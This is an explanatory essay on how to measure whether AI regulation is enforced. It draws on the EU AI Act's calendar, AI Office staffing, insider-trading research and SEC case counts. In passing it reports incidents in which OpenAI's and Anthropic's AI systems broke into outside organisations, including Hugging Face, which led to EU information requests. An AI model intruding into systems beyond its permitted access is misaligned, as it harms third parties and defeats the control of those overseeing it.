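# Measuring Whether AI Regulation Is Enforced

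## What it means to enforce an AI rule

Governments regulate artificial intelligence by placing legal duties on the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them. A developer may have to test a model before release, keep records of how it trained the model, label synthetic images or report serious incidents to an authority. The best-known such law is the European Union's AI Act. Its scope includes general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind the leading chatbots. Enforcement is what an authority does to detect, stop and punish breaches of a binding rule and to deter further ones.

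Legislation creates the duty, and guidance explains how to meet it. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can drop without breaking any law, so an authority has nothing to enforce. Compliance is harder to separate from enforcement because it is what enforcement aims for, but firms also comply for reasons other than fear of the authority. The OECD's *Compendium of good practices in promoting, monitoring and enforcing environmental compliance* (2022) lists customers, investors, insurers and honesty among those reasons. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* (Alm and Shimshack, 2014) surveys research on pollution, workplace safety and tax, and concludes that inspections and sanctions do deter polluters but that deterrence cannot explain all of the observed behaviour. So a high compliance rate (the share of those covered by a rule who obey it) does not prove that anyone enforced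 the rule. Firms may also disobey a rule that an authority is actively enforcing.

Even specialists define enforcement differently. The OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014) includes everything a state does to promote compliance, including giving information and advice. The 2022 compendium uses the word only for the response to a breach and classes inspections separately, as "compliance monitoring".

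Whether the EU has started enforcing its AI Act depends on which definition is used. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of digital policy, said that "our AI Office has started enforcing these rules". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that she was referring to requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI systems had got into outside organisations. On the broad definition she was right. On the narrow one the office was still monitoring, since a request for information comes before any finding of breach. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office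 Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) noted that legal experts also dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. A sensible middle course is to count detection as enforcement, because no punishment can happen without it, but to exclude advice. The requests would then count as an early step in enforcement.

### From announcement to effect

Suppose a company called Tarn sells a chatbot that gives advice on medicines. Its government announces a rule that companies must test each new version for dangerous dosage advice before releasing it, keep the results, and hold back any version that fails. Tarn releases its spring version without testing it. There are eleven steps between announcing the rule and changing what chatbot makers do, and the rule can fail at any of them.

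| Link | How the rule can stop there | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Law passed | Parliament drops the bill, so Tarn owes nothing | The statute book |
| Duty in force | The law passes, but the testing duty starts in two years | Start dates of the duties |
| Penalty power in force | Tarn must test, but for another year nobody may fine it | Start dates of the penalty clauses |
| Authority named and staffed | The ministry has picked no regulator, or has given it four people | Appointments, budgets, headcount |
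| Conduct monitored | The regulator has staff, who never ask Tarn for its records | Inspections, audits, requests for information |
| Breach detected | Tarn sends in last year's test results and the inspector does not notice | Breaches found, set against an estimate of breaches committed |
| Action taken | The inspector notices, and the file stays in a drawer | Counts of warnings, orders and cases |
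| Penalty ordered | The regulator closes the case in return for a promise | Fines announced |
| Penalty paid | Tarn appeals, or goes bankrupt | Fines collected |
| Breach corrected | Tarn pays and goes on selling the untested version | A check on the product after the case |
| Conduct changed across the industry | Tarn now tests, and its forty rivals still do not | The compliance rate, or the number of users who get dangerous advice |

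Providers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act from August 2025, a year before the Commission gained the powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Measuring one stage of enforcement reveals little about the later stages. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), for example, scores a policy's enforceability largely from its text: whether it sets up ways to monitor compliance, whether it specifies penalties, and whether it has the force of primary legislation. These criteria are a fair way to judge drafting, but the rule on chatbots could meet all of them even if the regulator had no staff.

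A low number at some link also doesn't always mean that the rule stopped there. In several European countries, an authority can order a firm to correct a breach and attach a conditional fine, which falls due only if the firm ignores the order. The OECD compendium reports that firms rarely pay these fines because the vast majority correct the breach in time, so the authority collects almost nothing even though the rule works. In Tarn's country, an equally low total might mean that nobody ever sent an order. The only way to distinguish the two cases is to look further down the chain, at whether firms corrected their breaches.

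### Activity and result

Staff and budgets are inputs. Outputs are what the authority does with them, such as inspections, cases or fines, and outcomes are what changes in the world. The US Environmental Protection Agency can report how many factories it inspected (output) and how much fine dust is in the air (outcome). The OECD's *Outcome Performance Measures of Environmental Compliance Assurance* divides outcomes into improvements in firms' behaviour and improvements in the environment. For the chatbot rule, the equivalents would be a larger share of makers testing their products and fewer people taking a harmful dose.

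Authorities mostly report outputs, usually because outcomes are hard to measure and seldom out of bad faith. In *Reporting Agency Performance*, a study of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Velikonja (2016) observed that most agencies cannot measure outcomes regularly or with any precision. Her extreme example is the Peace Corps, whose mission is world peace and friendship, and which relies on volunteers' reports that they put an American in touch with a local. Environmental authorities are better able to measure outcomes, but the development of outcome indicators has slowed there over the past decade, mostly for lack of money to collect and manage the data, according to the OECD compendium.

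An output, such as the number of cases brought, depends on both the conduct of firms and the work of the authority. An authority brings 20 cases whether it catches 10% of 200 firms that break a rule or 40% of 50. Velikonja makes the same point about securities fraud, which is much more common towards the end of an investment boom, so the SEC's case count would change from year to year even if its detection rate stayed the same.

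Outputs also tend to leave out informal action, which is pressure without a legal decision, such as a warning letter, a meeting or a "compliance dialogue". Formal action is a legal step on the record, such as a complaint, an order or a fine. In Finland, a company that breaches environmental rules may first present a plan to put things right, and the authority issues a formal compliance notice only if the plan is missing or inadequate. It issued 36 such notices nationwide between 2015 and 2019. Finland probably does enforce its environmental law despite this small number, since the OECD compendium describes the notice as a fallback in a system built on negotiation. Still, outsiders can check very little of the informal route, because a meeting may leave no public record whether it ended the breach or let the company off.

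### Five tests for a measure

A measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, once reported that it cooperated with criminal prosecutors and other agencies in 100% of its investigations. Velikonja found that the commission's method counted only the investigations it had referred to others, so the figure had to be 100%.

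A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when different people, or the same body in different years, apply it to the same facts. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, stated in its annual report that it had returned $38.58 million to consumers for 2014, but gave the sum as $65.2 million on its website. The derivatives regulator's 100% would pass this test because it would come out the same every year, but it would still be useless.

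A measure should also be hard to manipulate by the people it evaluates. The same derivatives regulator tracked the share of investigations it closed within twelve months. After that share fell, the agency decided to count those closed within eighteen months instead. There may have been good reasons for the change, but it raises the number even if nobody works faster. US agencies largely choose their own targets, and one that misses a target three years in a row can face a proposal to cut its budget. Even an honest count can create bad incentives. The OECD's toolkit for inspectorates warns that an agency judged by the number of violations it finds has a reason to prefer low compliance, because that guarantees more violations to find.

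Speed is how soon a measure changes after the thing it measures changes. The SEC files a case on average 21 to 22 months after it opens an informal investigation, so this year's cases mostly reflect decisions investigators made the year before last about even older conduct.

The remaining test is comparability across authorities, and few measures do well on it. French environmental inspectors must draw up a statement of criminal offence for every case of non-compliance they find, whereas criminal cases are exceptional in the Nordic countries and Japan. Ranking these countries by criminal referrals would therefore measure differences in their legal traditions. Authorities also use different terms. The OECD's *Findings of a Review of Performance Measurement of Chemicals Management Systems* (2019) found no common terminology for performance measurement among programmes that all do roughly the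 same job. These problems will arise early for AI rules, because national regulators in the member states are responsible for much of the AI Act's enforcement.

Faster measures of enforcement tend to be less valid because the chain from a law to its outcomes takes time. Anyone can check when a law passes or a penalty power begins, and can find out within months whether a regulator has hired anybody. The measures closest to what people want from a rule are available only after the investigation, the appeal and the correction. The OECD's toolkit lists other difficulties with measuring outcomes, including poor data and the problem of deciding what caused a change, and suggests using compliance levels as a substitute.

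The conflict has exceptions. Metzenbaum (2015) describes the clean-up of the Charles River in Massachusetts from the mid-1990s, which relied on frequent measurements of results at many points to judge progress and decide where to look next. That worked because water samples showed the result directly. Most AI rules don't allow a similar check, but some do. For example, an outsider could ask Tarn's chatbot a hundred questions about dosage.

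### Why AI conduct is hard to observe

AI rules are hard to enforce partly because companies replace or alter their models within months. An investigation as slow as the SEC's average would reach its first formal step long after the company had stopped selling the version in question, so the regulator might prove the breach and have nothing left to correct.

Much of what the rules cover also happens inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) looks at systems that developers use themselves and never sell. These systems can change without a public release, which would give a regulator a natural moment to check them. The paper proposes fines scaled to revenue and personal liability for executives, but concedes that an authority can impose neither unless it knows that a violation occurred. A firm weighs a fine against the chance of being caught, so a very large penalty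 may not help much. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The AI Office's powers were still some weeks away, but powers to demand documents are most useful to a regulator that already suspects a violation.

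AI rules also impose a different kind of duty from a pollution permit, which may cap the grams of a chemical in a litre of waste water. They more often require a document or a process, such as a risk assessment, technical documentation, a policy on training data or, under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, a published bias audit. It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a document exists than that its contents are true. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) considers software that would judge automatically whether an AI system complies. Such software faces the same problem as a human inspector, because it needs all the information about the system that bears on the law, including how the company handled its data, and some of that information may come from sources that can't be trusted. Where facts are missing, the software's likely error is to pass a system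 that breaks the rules.

Outsiders who work only from public records face the opposite risk. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 AI incidents and found no evidence in 77.1% of them of the monitoring that the AI Act requires once a system is on the market. The study kept a separate category for "insufficient evidence", because missing documents can mean that a company did nothing or only that it published nothing. Even so, the 77.1% figure is not a reliable measure of lawbreaking. The monitoring duty is part of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and according to 高, those rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems only from December 2027. Some of the companies involved may have monitored their products carefully without disclosing it, and many were not yet legally required to monitor them.

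## Laws, deadlines and staff as evidence of enforcement

The earliest evidence about a new rule's enforcement is that parliament has passed the law, its start date has arrived, and the government has named an authority, which has hired staff. These facts are easy to check, but it is less clear how well they predict what the authority does next. Securities regulation offers a good test, because dozens of countries adopted the same prohibition within a few decades and researchers could later check which of them had enforced it.

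### Laws without cases

Insider trading means dealing in a company's shares using information that the public does not have. *The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) examined all 103 countries that had stock markets. Of these, 87 had a law against insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone under it. Before 1990 the figures were 34 and 9. The number of countries with a law they had never used therefore rose from 25 to 49 during the 1990s, while a count of laws alone would have shown rapid progress.

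The same figures show that having a law is only weak evidence of enforcement. Of the 103 countries with stock markets, 38 (37%) had prosecuted someone for insider trading. The share was 44% among countries with a law against it and zero among those without one.

To see whether investors responded to the laws, Bhattacharya and Daouk also examined the cost of equity, which is the return investors demand for holding a company's shares. Outsiders who suspect they are trading against insiders will pay less for a share, so companies have to offer a higher return. An effective ban on insider trading should therefore lower the cost of equity. The study used monthly data from 1969 to 1998 for developed markets and from 1988 to 1998 for developing ones. It adjusted each country's returns for risk and tested whether they changed after the law and after the first prosecution, controlling for influences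 such as market liberalisation, liquidity and exchange-rate risk. The cost of equity did not change after countries introduced the law, but it fell significantly after the first prosecution.

However, a government that prosecutes an insider for the first time may also have appointed a tougher regulator, tightened its accounting rules or repaired its courts in the same few years, and any of these reforms could reassure investors. The controls can account for only some of this. Causation may also run the other way, if changes in the cost of equity prompt governments to legislate or prosecute. Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009) allowed for this possibility when they returned to the data in *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law*, and found that the timing of laws and prosecutions was not independent of the cost of equity. The effect of enforcement may also differ between markets. *Insider trading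 laws and stock price informativeness*, which covers 48 countries from 1980 to 2003, found that share prices in developed markets reflected more information about individual firms after the first enforcement, but found no significant change in emerging markets.

These doubts weaken the claim that prosecutions lowered the cost of equity. They matter less for the finding that laws alone left it unchanged, and they don't affect the count of 49 countries with an unused law. But that count is imperfect, because some of those countries may have disciplined insiders without going to court, and a single old case was enough to put a country among the 38 counted as enforcing their law.

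The 2009 paper also found that an unenforced law can be worse than no law. In emerging markets, the cost of equity rose when a country banned insider trading but did not enforce the ban, though there was no such effect in developed countries. Bhattacharya and Daouk argue that some insiders obey the law anyway, which leaves less competition for those who don't. The lawbreakers then have more to gain from collecting better information, and they take more from outsiders than before. This argument applies only where breaking the rule harms others but also protects the rule-breaker against other people's breaches. It does not apply to pollution, because polluting does not protect a factory from its neighbour's smoke.

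Rules on testing AI products may be closer to the insider trading case. If Tarn, the imaginary chatbot maker, obeys an unenforced testing rule while its forty rivals ignore it, the rivals release their products sooner and may take Tarn's customers. More people would then ask untested chatbots about their medicines. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to treat an unenforced AI law as a harmless first step.

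Clear drafting did not reliably indicate enforcement either. Pakistan's ban explicitly barred anyone associated with a company in the previous six months from trading on its unpublished price-sensitive information, yet Pakistan had not enforced it by the end of 1998. The United States was the first country to ban insider trading and the first to enforce a ban, but it relies on a general antifraud rule that does not contain the words "insider trading".

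Counting AI laws has the same defects, and it also doesn't show when a law's provisions take effect or are delayed. A count would have included the EU's AI Act from August 2024, when it entered into force, although its first prohibitions took effect only in February 2025, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The count would not have changed when the duties on model providers began, when the Commission gained the power to fine those providers, or when the EU in 2026 postponed the main duties on stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

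### Staff and budgets

A government that pays for inspectors has spent money it could have used elsewhere, so resources might be a better sign of intent than legislation. Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, tested this idea against the usual method of scoring regulators on their legal powers. The best-known scoring system gave points for independence from the government, powers to investigate and order remedies, and the range of criminal penalties. Countries with high scores did not reliably have larger stock markets, and the World Bank had concluded that public enforcement mattered less to those markets than private monitoring and lawsuits.

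Jackson and Roe replaced the scores with two simpler measures, the securities regulator's staff per million people and its budget per billion dollars of national income. Their main sample had staff figures for 38 countries and budgets for 34. Canada had nearly 39 regulators per million people and Spain just over eight, although their economies were similar in size.

Regulators' legal powers often did not match their resources. France scored 0.77 on the powers index, well above average, but its regulator's budget was about a third of the average relative to its economy. The Netherlands had slightly below-average powers and well-above-average resources. Researchers also used a second index of legal powers, which was almost unrelated to the first (correlation −0.11), so at least one of the two, and possibly both, must have been a poor measure of enforcement.

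The paper then repeats the earlier research with four measures of a stock market's size: the total value of its shares, trading volume, the number of domestic firms and the number of new listings. Staff or budgets had a statistically significant relationship with market size in 14 of 16 tests, compared with 3 of 12 for the powers index. When a test included both kinds of measure, staff or budgets were significant in seven of eight cases and powers in one.

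Regulators' resources predicted market size clearly better than their legal powers did, but this doesn't show that regulators made the markets grow. Hong Kong and Luxembourg had the best-resourced regulators in the sample, and both are financial centres whose large markets give the state a reason to hire more supervisors. Jackson and Roe thought that causation probably ran in both directions and that their data could not separate the two. Their results also weakened when they reduced the influence of unusual countries. Market size is also a very indirect measure of what a regulator does, since markets can grow for many reasons other than honest trading.

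A more basic reply is that staff and money show what a regulator could do, not what it does. Jackson and Roe concede this. A large agency can be staffed with political appointees who do very little, while a small one that chooses its cases well can deter a whole industry. Britain and the United States gave their regulators similar resources, but the American authorities imposed many more public sanctions. Jackson and Roe considered counting sanctions instead but decided against it, partly because many countries published no figures and partly because a low count could mean either that a regulator is idle or that it is so well equipped that nobody dares to break its rules.

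*Public enforcement of securities market rules* (Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann, 2014) examined the SEC from shortly after the Second World War to 2010 and found that increases in its resources led to more enforcement activity and better compliance. This partly answers the objection that funding may not lead to enforcement, but only for an agency with decades of experience in bringing cases. A new AI authority has no such record, so we can't yet estimate from its headcount how many investigations it will carry out.

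### The AI Act's calendar

Different parts of the AI Act take effect on different dates. The table takes the date for the prohibitions from Christoph and the other dates from the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

| Duties | Companies must comply from | Enforcement possible from |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain harmful practices | February 2025 | August 2026, for the AI Office |
| General-purpose models released since August 2025 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
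| General-purpose models released earlier | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2028 | August 2028 |

The Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The start date is conclusive evidence that the model rules could not be formally enforced in the year before it, but for the months since, it shows only that the Commission may enforce them.

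Officials have not always kept that distinction. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that "the AI Act is fully enforced" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information eighteen days earlier. The duties on high-risk systems were still more than a year away, and older models had until the following summer to comply. Regnier had been asked whether the law let the Commission act on incidents involving OpenAI's agents, so he may have meant, correctly, that the relevant powers were in force. But a reader who took "enforced" literally would have been misled about most of the Act.

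National authorities were further behind. Each member state had to notify the Commission of a single contact point for market surveillance by 2 August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高. A missing notification doesn't prove that a country has no regulator, because a government may have appointed one without notifying the Commission. The figure is also several months old. Even so, it raises doubts about enforcement of the parts of the Act that depend on national regulators, which include the rules for most high-risk systems. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it said success would depend on member states naming authorities and giving them adequate resources (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

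### Thirty-six people and a year of dialogue

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. On Jackson and Roe's scale, that is about 0.08 people per million EU inhabitants, a hundredth of the figure for Spain's securities regulator. Staff per firm covered would be a fairer measure than staff per inhabitant, because a securities regulator watches thousands of companies and brokers, whereas few companies build general-purpose models. In August the AI Office questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. The evaluation unit has roughly one person for each of those companies, and evaluating models is additional work.

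Whether 36 people are enough depends on the work. A team of that size can manage to read 30 sets of documents, but testing several leading models for dangerous abilities is much harder. Christoph judged the office significantly under-resourced for its mandate and cited a report by the non-profit Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That target covers supervision as a whole, so 36 out of 160 is not a measure of the office's progress. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, who are not included in its staff count.

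In its first year of supervision, the office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", meetings with model makers about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the office's "first tool of choice". The office planned to continue and perhaps intensify them after August 2026, and to use its formal powers where talking was not enough.

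Because this action is informal, outsiders can't tell whether a dialogue was productive unless the office publishes what changed. Staff numbers don't show this either, since productive and fruitless meetings take up the same working hours.

The August requests partly show how the informal phase had gone. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries about copyright. So after a year of binding duties without penalties, the office was still unsatisfied with at least 30 companies. Some of them may have broken no rule, because answering an informal enquiry is voluntary and the makers of older models have until August 2027 to publish a summary. But the informal dialogues do not seem to have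 been sufficient for those companies, and the Commission evidently did not think they were.

### From the first requests to December 2026

In August, the office sent out a separate set of questions about security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that they went to some developers of the most advanced models. The office asked how these developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. Other leading developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Not being sent the questions could therefore be a sign of good cooperation, which is one of several difficulties with counting formal actions.

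Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reported that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complicated than the title suggested. The office began using its powers with these letters. Unlike in the dialogues, companies have a legal duty to answer the letters. If one doesn't, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to respond.

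The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their AI systems' attacks followed in October (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised the questions, which covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also described an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what companies tell it, since the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

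On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted the Commission as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026 the Commission had announced no formal proceedings or fines against a model provider under the Act.

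Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the office is unwilling to impose one. The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission also enforces directly against the largest companies. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the duties taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these proceedings led to a fine in the first year. The Commission had more staff for that work than the AI Office has now, and years of experience with competition cases.

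The AI Act was therefore at different stages for different companies. For makers of recent general-purpose models, the authority had powers and was monitoring conduct. For makers of most high-risk systems, the duties had not begun, and in many countries it was unclear whether a regulator would be ready when they did. The laws, dates and staff figures show that enforcement was possible for the first group but not yet for the second. No one could have predicted from them that the AI Office would send its first requests within three weeks of gaining its powers. Whether it will open a case against OpenAI or Anthropic is also impossible to tell from this evidence, because that depends on what the companies' replies contain and on how the Commission reads a law that exempts research.

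## Counting cases

Once an authority has powers and staff, the most common evidence that it uses them is the number of cases it brings. Anyone can compare this year's number with last year's, so case counts attract headlines. When the SEC reported a record 755 enforcement actions for the fiscal year that ended in September 2014, it spoke of a "very strong year for enforcement", as Velikonja recounts. The reasoning is that more cases mean more enforcement, and it rests on five assumptions:

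- Firms break the rules about as often as before, so more cases mean that a breach is more likely to lead to one.
- The authority counts the same things each year and counts each of them once.
- This year's cases are about as serious as last year's.
- The authority has not swapped informal pressure for formal cases, or the reverse.
- The year used for comparison was a normal one.

### Ten cases from two regulators

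The number of cases depends on four quantities:

cases = firms covered × share in breach × share of breaches detected × share of detected breaches acted on

The formula assumes that each offending firm faces at most one case and that the authority never pursues an innocent firm.

Two countries can bring the same number of cases even if an offender is four times as likely to face one in the second country as in the first. Suppose each country has a rule that covers 1,000 firms, and each authority acts on half the breaches it detects. In the first country, 40% of the firms break the rule and the authority detects 5% of the breaches, so it finds 20 and brings 10 cases. In the second, 10% of the firms break the rule and the authority detects 20% of the breaches, so it also finds 20 and brings 10 cases. A firm that breaks the rule has a 1 in 40 chance of facing a case in the first country, where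 390 offenders escape, and a 1 in 10 chance in the second, where 90 escape.

Successful enforcement can make the count fall. If the first country's authority raises its detection rate from 5% to 20% while 400 firms are breaking the rule, its cases rise from 10 to 40. If this deters most of those firms and only 100 still break the rule the next year, the total drops back to 10. Someone who saw only the yearly totals might conclude that the authority had lost interest after one good year.

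To tell these situations apart, we need an estimate of how many firms break the rule, and few authorities have one. Some don't even know how many firms they cover. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees about 800,000 factories, sewage plants and other sites. *Environmental Protection* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that EPA officials described that number as a rough estimate.

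The number of firms that AI law covers will change abruptly. When the EU AI Act's main duties on high-risk systems begin, many more companies will be able to breach the Act. Case counts will probably rise in the following years even if regulators get no better at detecting breaches.

### One offender, three actions

In May 2013 the SEC sued a lawyer named Robert Gist for defrauding customers of at least $5.4 million. It then opened two follow-on actions, which are further proceedings against the same party for the same conduct. One was to ban Gist from the securities industry, and the other was to stop Gist from practising before the SEC as a lawyer. All three cases arose from one investigation, and each was counted in that year's total.

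To find out how much such cases mattered, Velikonja went through the 9,679 actions the SEC listed for fiscal 2000 to 2014 and separated new cases from follow-on actions and duplicates. In a duplicate, the SEC sued the same defendant at the same time in court and before its own judges. Follow-on and duplicate actions grew from 23% to 34% of the total during the period.

Removing follow-on and duplicate actions makes the SEC's record look considerably less impressive. The official total rose by 50%, from 503 actions in 2000 to 755 in 2014. Without them, it rose by 31%, from 388 to 507, and peaked in 2009. Velikonja also removed contempt proceedings, which punish people for disobeying earlier orders, and cases against companies that had failed to file their periodic reports. The number of remaining actions was roughly flat from 2002 to 2014.

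A flat total isn't a failure, and Velikonja doesn't treat it as one, since an agency with constant resources has no reason to bring a larger number of serious cases every year. Follow-on actions also have value. A ban from the industry may protect investors better than a fine that the offender never pays. Subtracting all follow-on actions also removes slightly too many cases, because some follow a criminal conviction or another agency's order and so are the SEC's only action against that person. These made up about a tenth or less of follow-on and duplicate actions from 2009 to 2013, but a third of follow-on actions in 2014. Velikonja proposed reporting follow-on actions separately.

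The distortion was worse in particular categories and could reverse a trend. The SEC appeared to pursue brokers harder after Bernard Madoff's fraud was exposed, averaging 121 actions a year in 2010–14, up from 89 in the previous decade. But new cases against brokers fell between 2010 and 2014, and bans for earlier offences hid the decline. Sometimes the error made the agency look worse. In 2008 the SEC announced a 45% increase in market manipulation cases, but the increase was 53% without follow-on actions. Because the error varies in size and direction, subtracting a standard percentage would not correct the published figures.

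The SEC disputed a number of the study's observations. Its enforcement director, Andrew Ceresney, replied that the agency had reported its numbers "consistently and transparently" for years and cared first about the quality of its cases (Lynch 2015). The first claim is a fair defence of the numbers' reliability, since the SEC had kept the same basic definition of an enforcement action throughout and published the lists that made the study possible. But it doesn't answer the objection about validity, because an agency can consistently count one offender three times. About a month after the draft began to circulate, the SEC reported follow-on actions separately for the first time.

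Congress's auditor, GAO, later reported in *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2019) that the SEC's enforcement division had written procedures for entering cases in its database but none for producing its annual report. Staff said the division's two directors decided at the end of each year which statistics to publish. GAO was concerned that the division could not document its checks, but did not test whether the published numbers were wrong. The SEC adopted written procedures in November 2020.

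### When the count becomes a target

Counting each offender once still gives minor and serious cases equal weight. A company's failure to file its reports, for example, is very easy to prove. The SEC does not have to show intent or even negligence, the company is usually an empty shell that never responds, and the only sanction is to cancel the registration of its shares. The SEC used to bring about ten such actions a year. From 2010 it brought more than a hundred a year, and their share of all its actions rose from 2% in fiscal 2003 to 20% in 2013.

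The agency had a reason to prefer easy cases, because it cites its case totals when it asks Congress for money. One of its lawyers said that counting cases was "built into the soul" of the enforcement division. This is a standard example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control.

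The law applies because a measure can rise without the thing it stands for. When nobody is rewarded for the number of cases, it gives some idea of how hard an agency is working, because bringing a case takes effort. Once budgets and careers depend on the number, staff look for easier ways to raise it. They can choose offences that are easy to prove or split one investigation into several actions. Splitting takes little extra work when the defendants have already agreed to settle. In one matter, the accounting profession's own regulator brought a single action against a small audit firm and two partners, while the SEC brought three.

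Velikonja found no evidence that the SEC split cases to improve its totals, and some splitting had a legal basis. When one man set up twenty sham mining companies, the SEC opened twenty proceedings because the law seemed to require one for each company's registration. A single order then dealt with all twenty.

The evidence about easy cases is stronger, but it also has another possible explanation. Until 2013 the SEC brought one or two cases a year under a technical rule on short selling around share offerings. It brought 23 in fiscal 2013 and 30 in 2014, most of them in September, just before the annual count closed. However, the SEC's chair at the time publicly favoured pursuing small infractions to show that the agency was watching. Cancelling the registrations of dormant shell companies also protects investors, because fraudsters use these companies in schemes to inflate share prices.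 The pattern fits Goodhart's law, but a sincere policy could have produced much of it.

September surges are not conclusive either, because a deadline can make people finish work sooner without making them choose worse work. The consultancy Brattle's *September 2025 SEC Enforcement Actions UPDATE* (2025) reports 235 SEC enforcement releases in September 2023 and 233 in September 2024, against a monthly average of 71 since late 2012. The surge has also continued under new SEC leadership, which says it doesn't judge itself by volume. Brattle counted roughly 308 actions for fiscal 2026, 99 of them in September, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Actions Drop to Estimated 308 in Fiscal 2026* (2026).

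A campaign against one kind of breach can also change the total. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Activity* shows that 26 of the SEC's 95 new actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2019 came from a single initiative, in which investment advisers reported their own breaches. All 26 were settled, with a median payment of $1 million, compared with $6 million in the other cases. If the count had fallen the next year, the end of the initiative could have been the reason, rather than weaker enforcement.

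### The dispute over 456 cases

The SEC filed 456 actions in fiscal 2025, down from 583 the year before. It counted 303 of them as standalone actions and 69 as follow-on actions, according to its release, reprinted on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The rest were presumably cases about missing reports, the SEC's usual third category. In the release, the SEC argued that its earlier leaders had misused resources "to pursue media headlines and run up numbers". It singled out 95 actions against firms that had failed to keep employees' messages and 13 cases about cryptocurrency registration and the definition of a dealer, and said that no direct harm to investors was identified in any of them.

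Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, saw the SEC's total of 456 cases as a collapse. Schiffrin (2026), in *The SEC is Supposed to Prevent Companies from Misleading Investors*, pointed out that the total was the lowest in at least twenty years. The previous low in that period was 574, in 2006. The SEC filed 200 of the 456 cases in the last three months of 2024, under the previous chair.

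The two sides were partly arguing about different things, and both made valid points. Schiffrin's historical totals exaggerate the decline because they include the follow-on actions that Velikonja removed. The comparison below uses Velikonja's figures for 2014 and the SEC's for 2025.

| Actions counted | Fiscal 2014 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 755 | 456 | −40% |
| Without follow-on and duplicate actions | 507 | 387 | −24% |
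| Also without cases about missing reports | about 395 | 303 | −23% |

The classifications may not match exactly, but it is clear enough that much of the apparent fall disappears and a fall of nearly a quarter remains. The choice of 2014 shouldn't matter much for the last line, because Velikonja found that this kind of enforcement had been roughly flat for twelve years.

The SEC's list of objectionable cases cannot explain the fall from 2024 either. Schiffrin subtracted all 108 from the 2024 total and still got 475, more than the later total of 456. That test is generous to the SEC because the cases were spread over several years. If a third of them were from fiscal 2024, the adjusted total for that year would be 547, and the drop to 456 would be 17%.

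It is harder to say how much of the change was due to the new leaders, who took over in January 2025. The SEC described an "unprecedented rush" to bring cases before then. Cases brought in that rush were no longer available to the new leaders, so comparing the periods before and after January overstates the change. Still, the shift was large for public companies and their subsidiaries. Actions against them fell by 30% in fiscal 2025, and 93% of those brought that year came before the change of administration, according to NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%* (2025). The enforcement division also lost nearly 20% of its staff, which probably affected how many breaches it could pursue.

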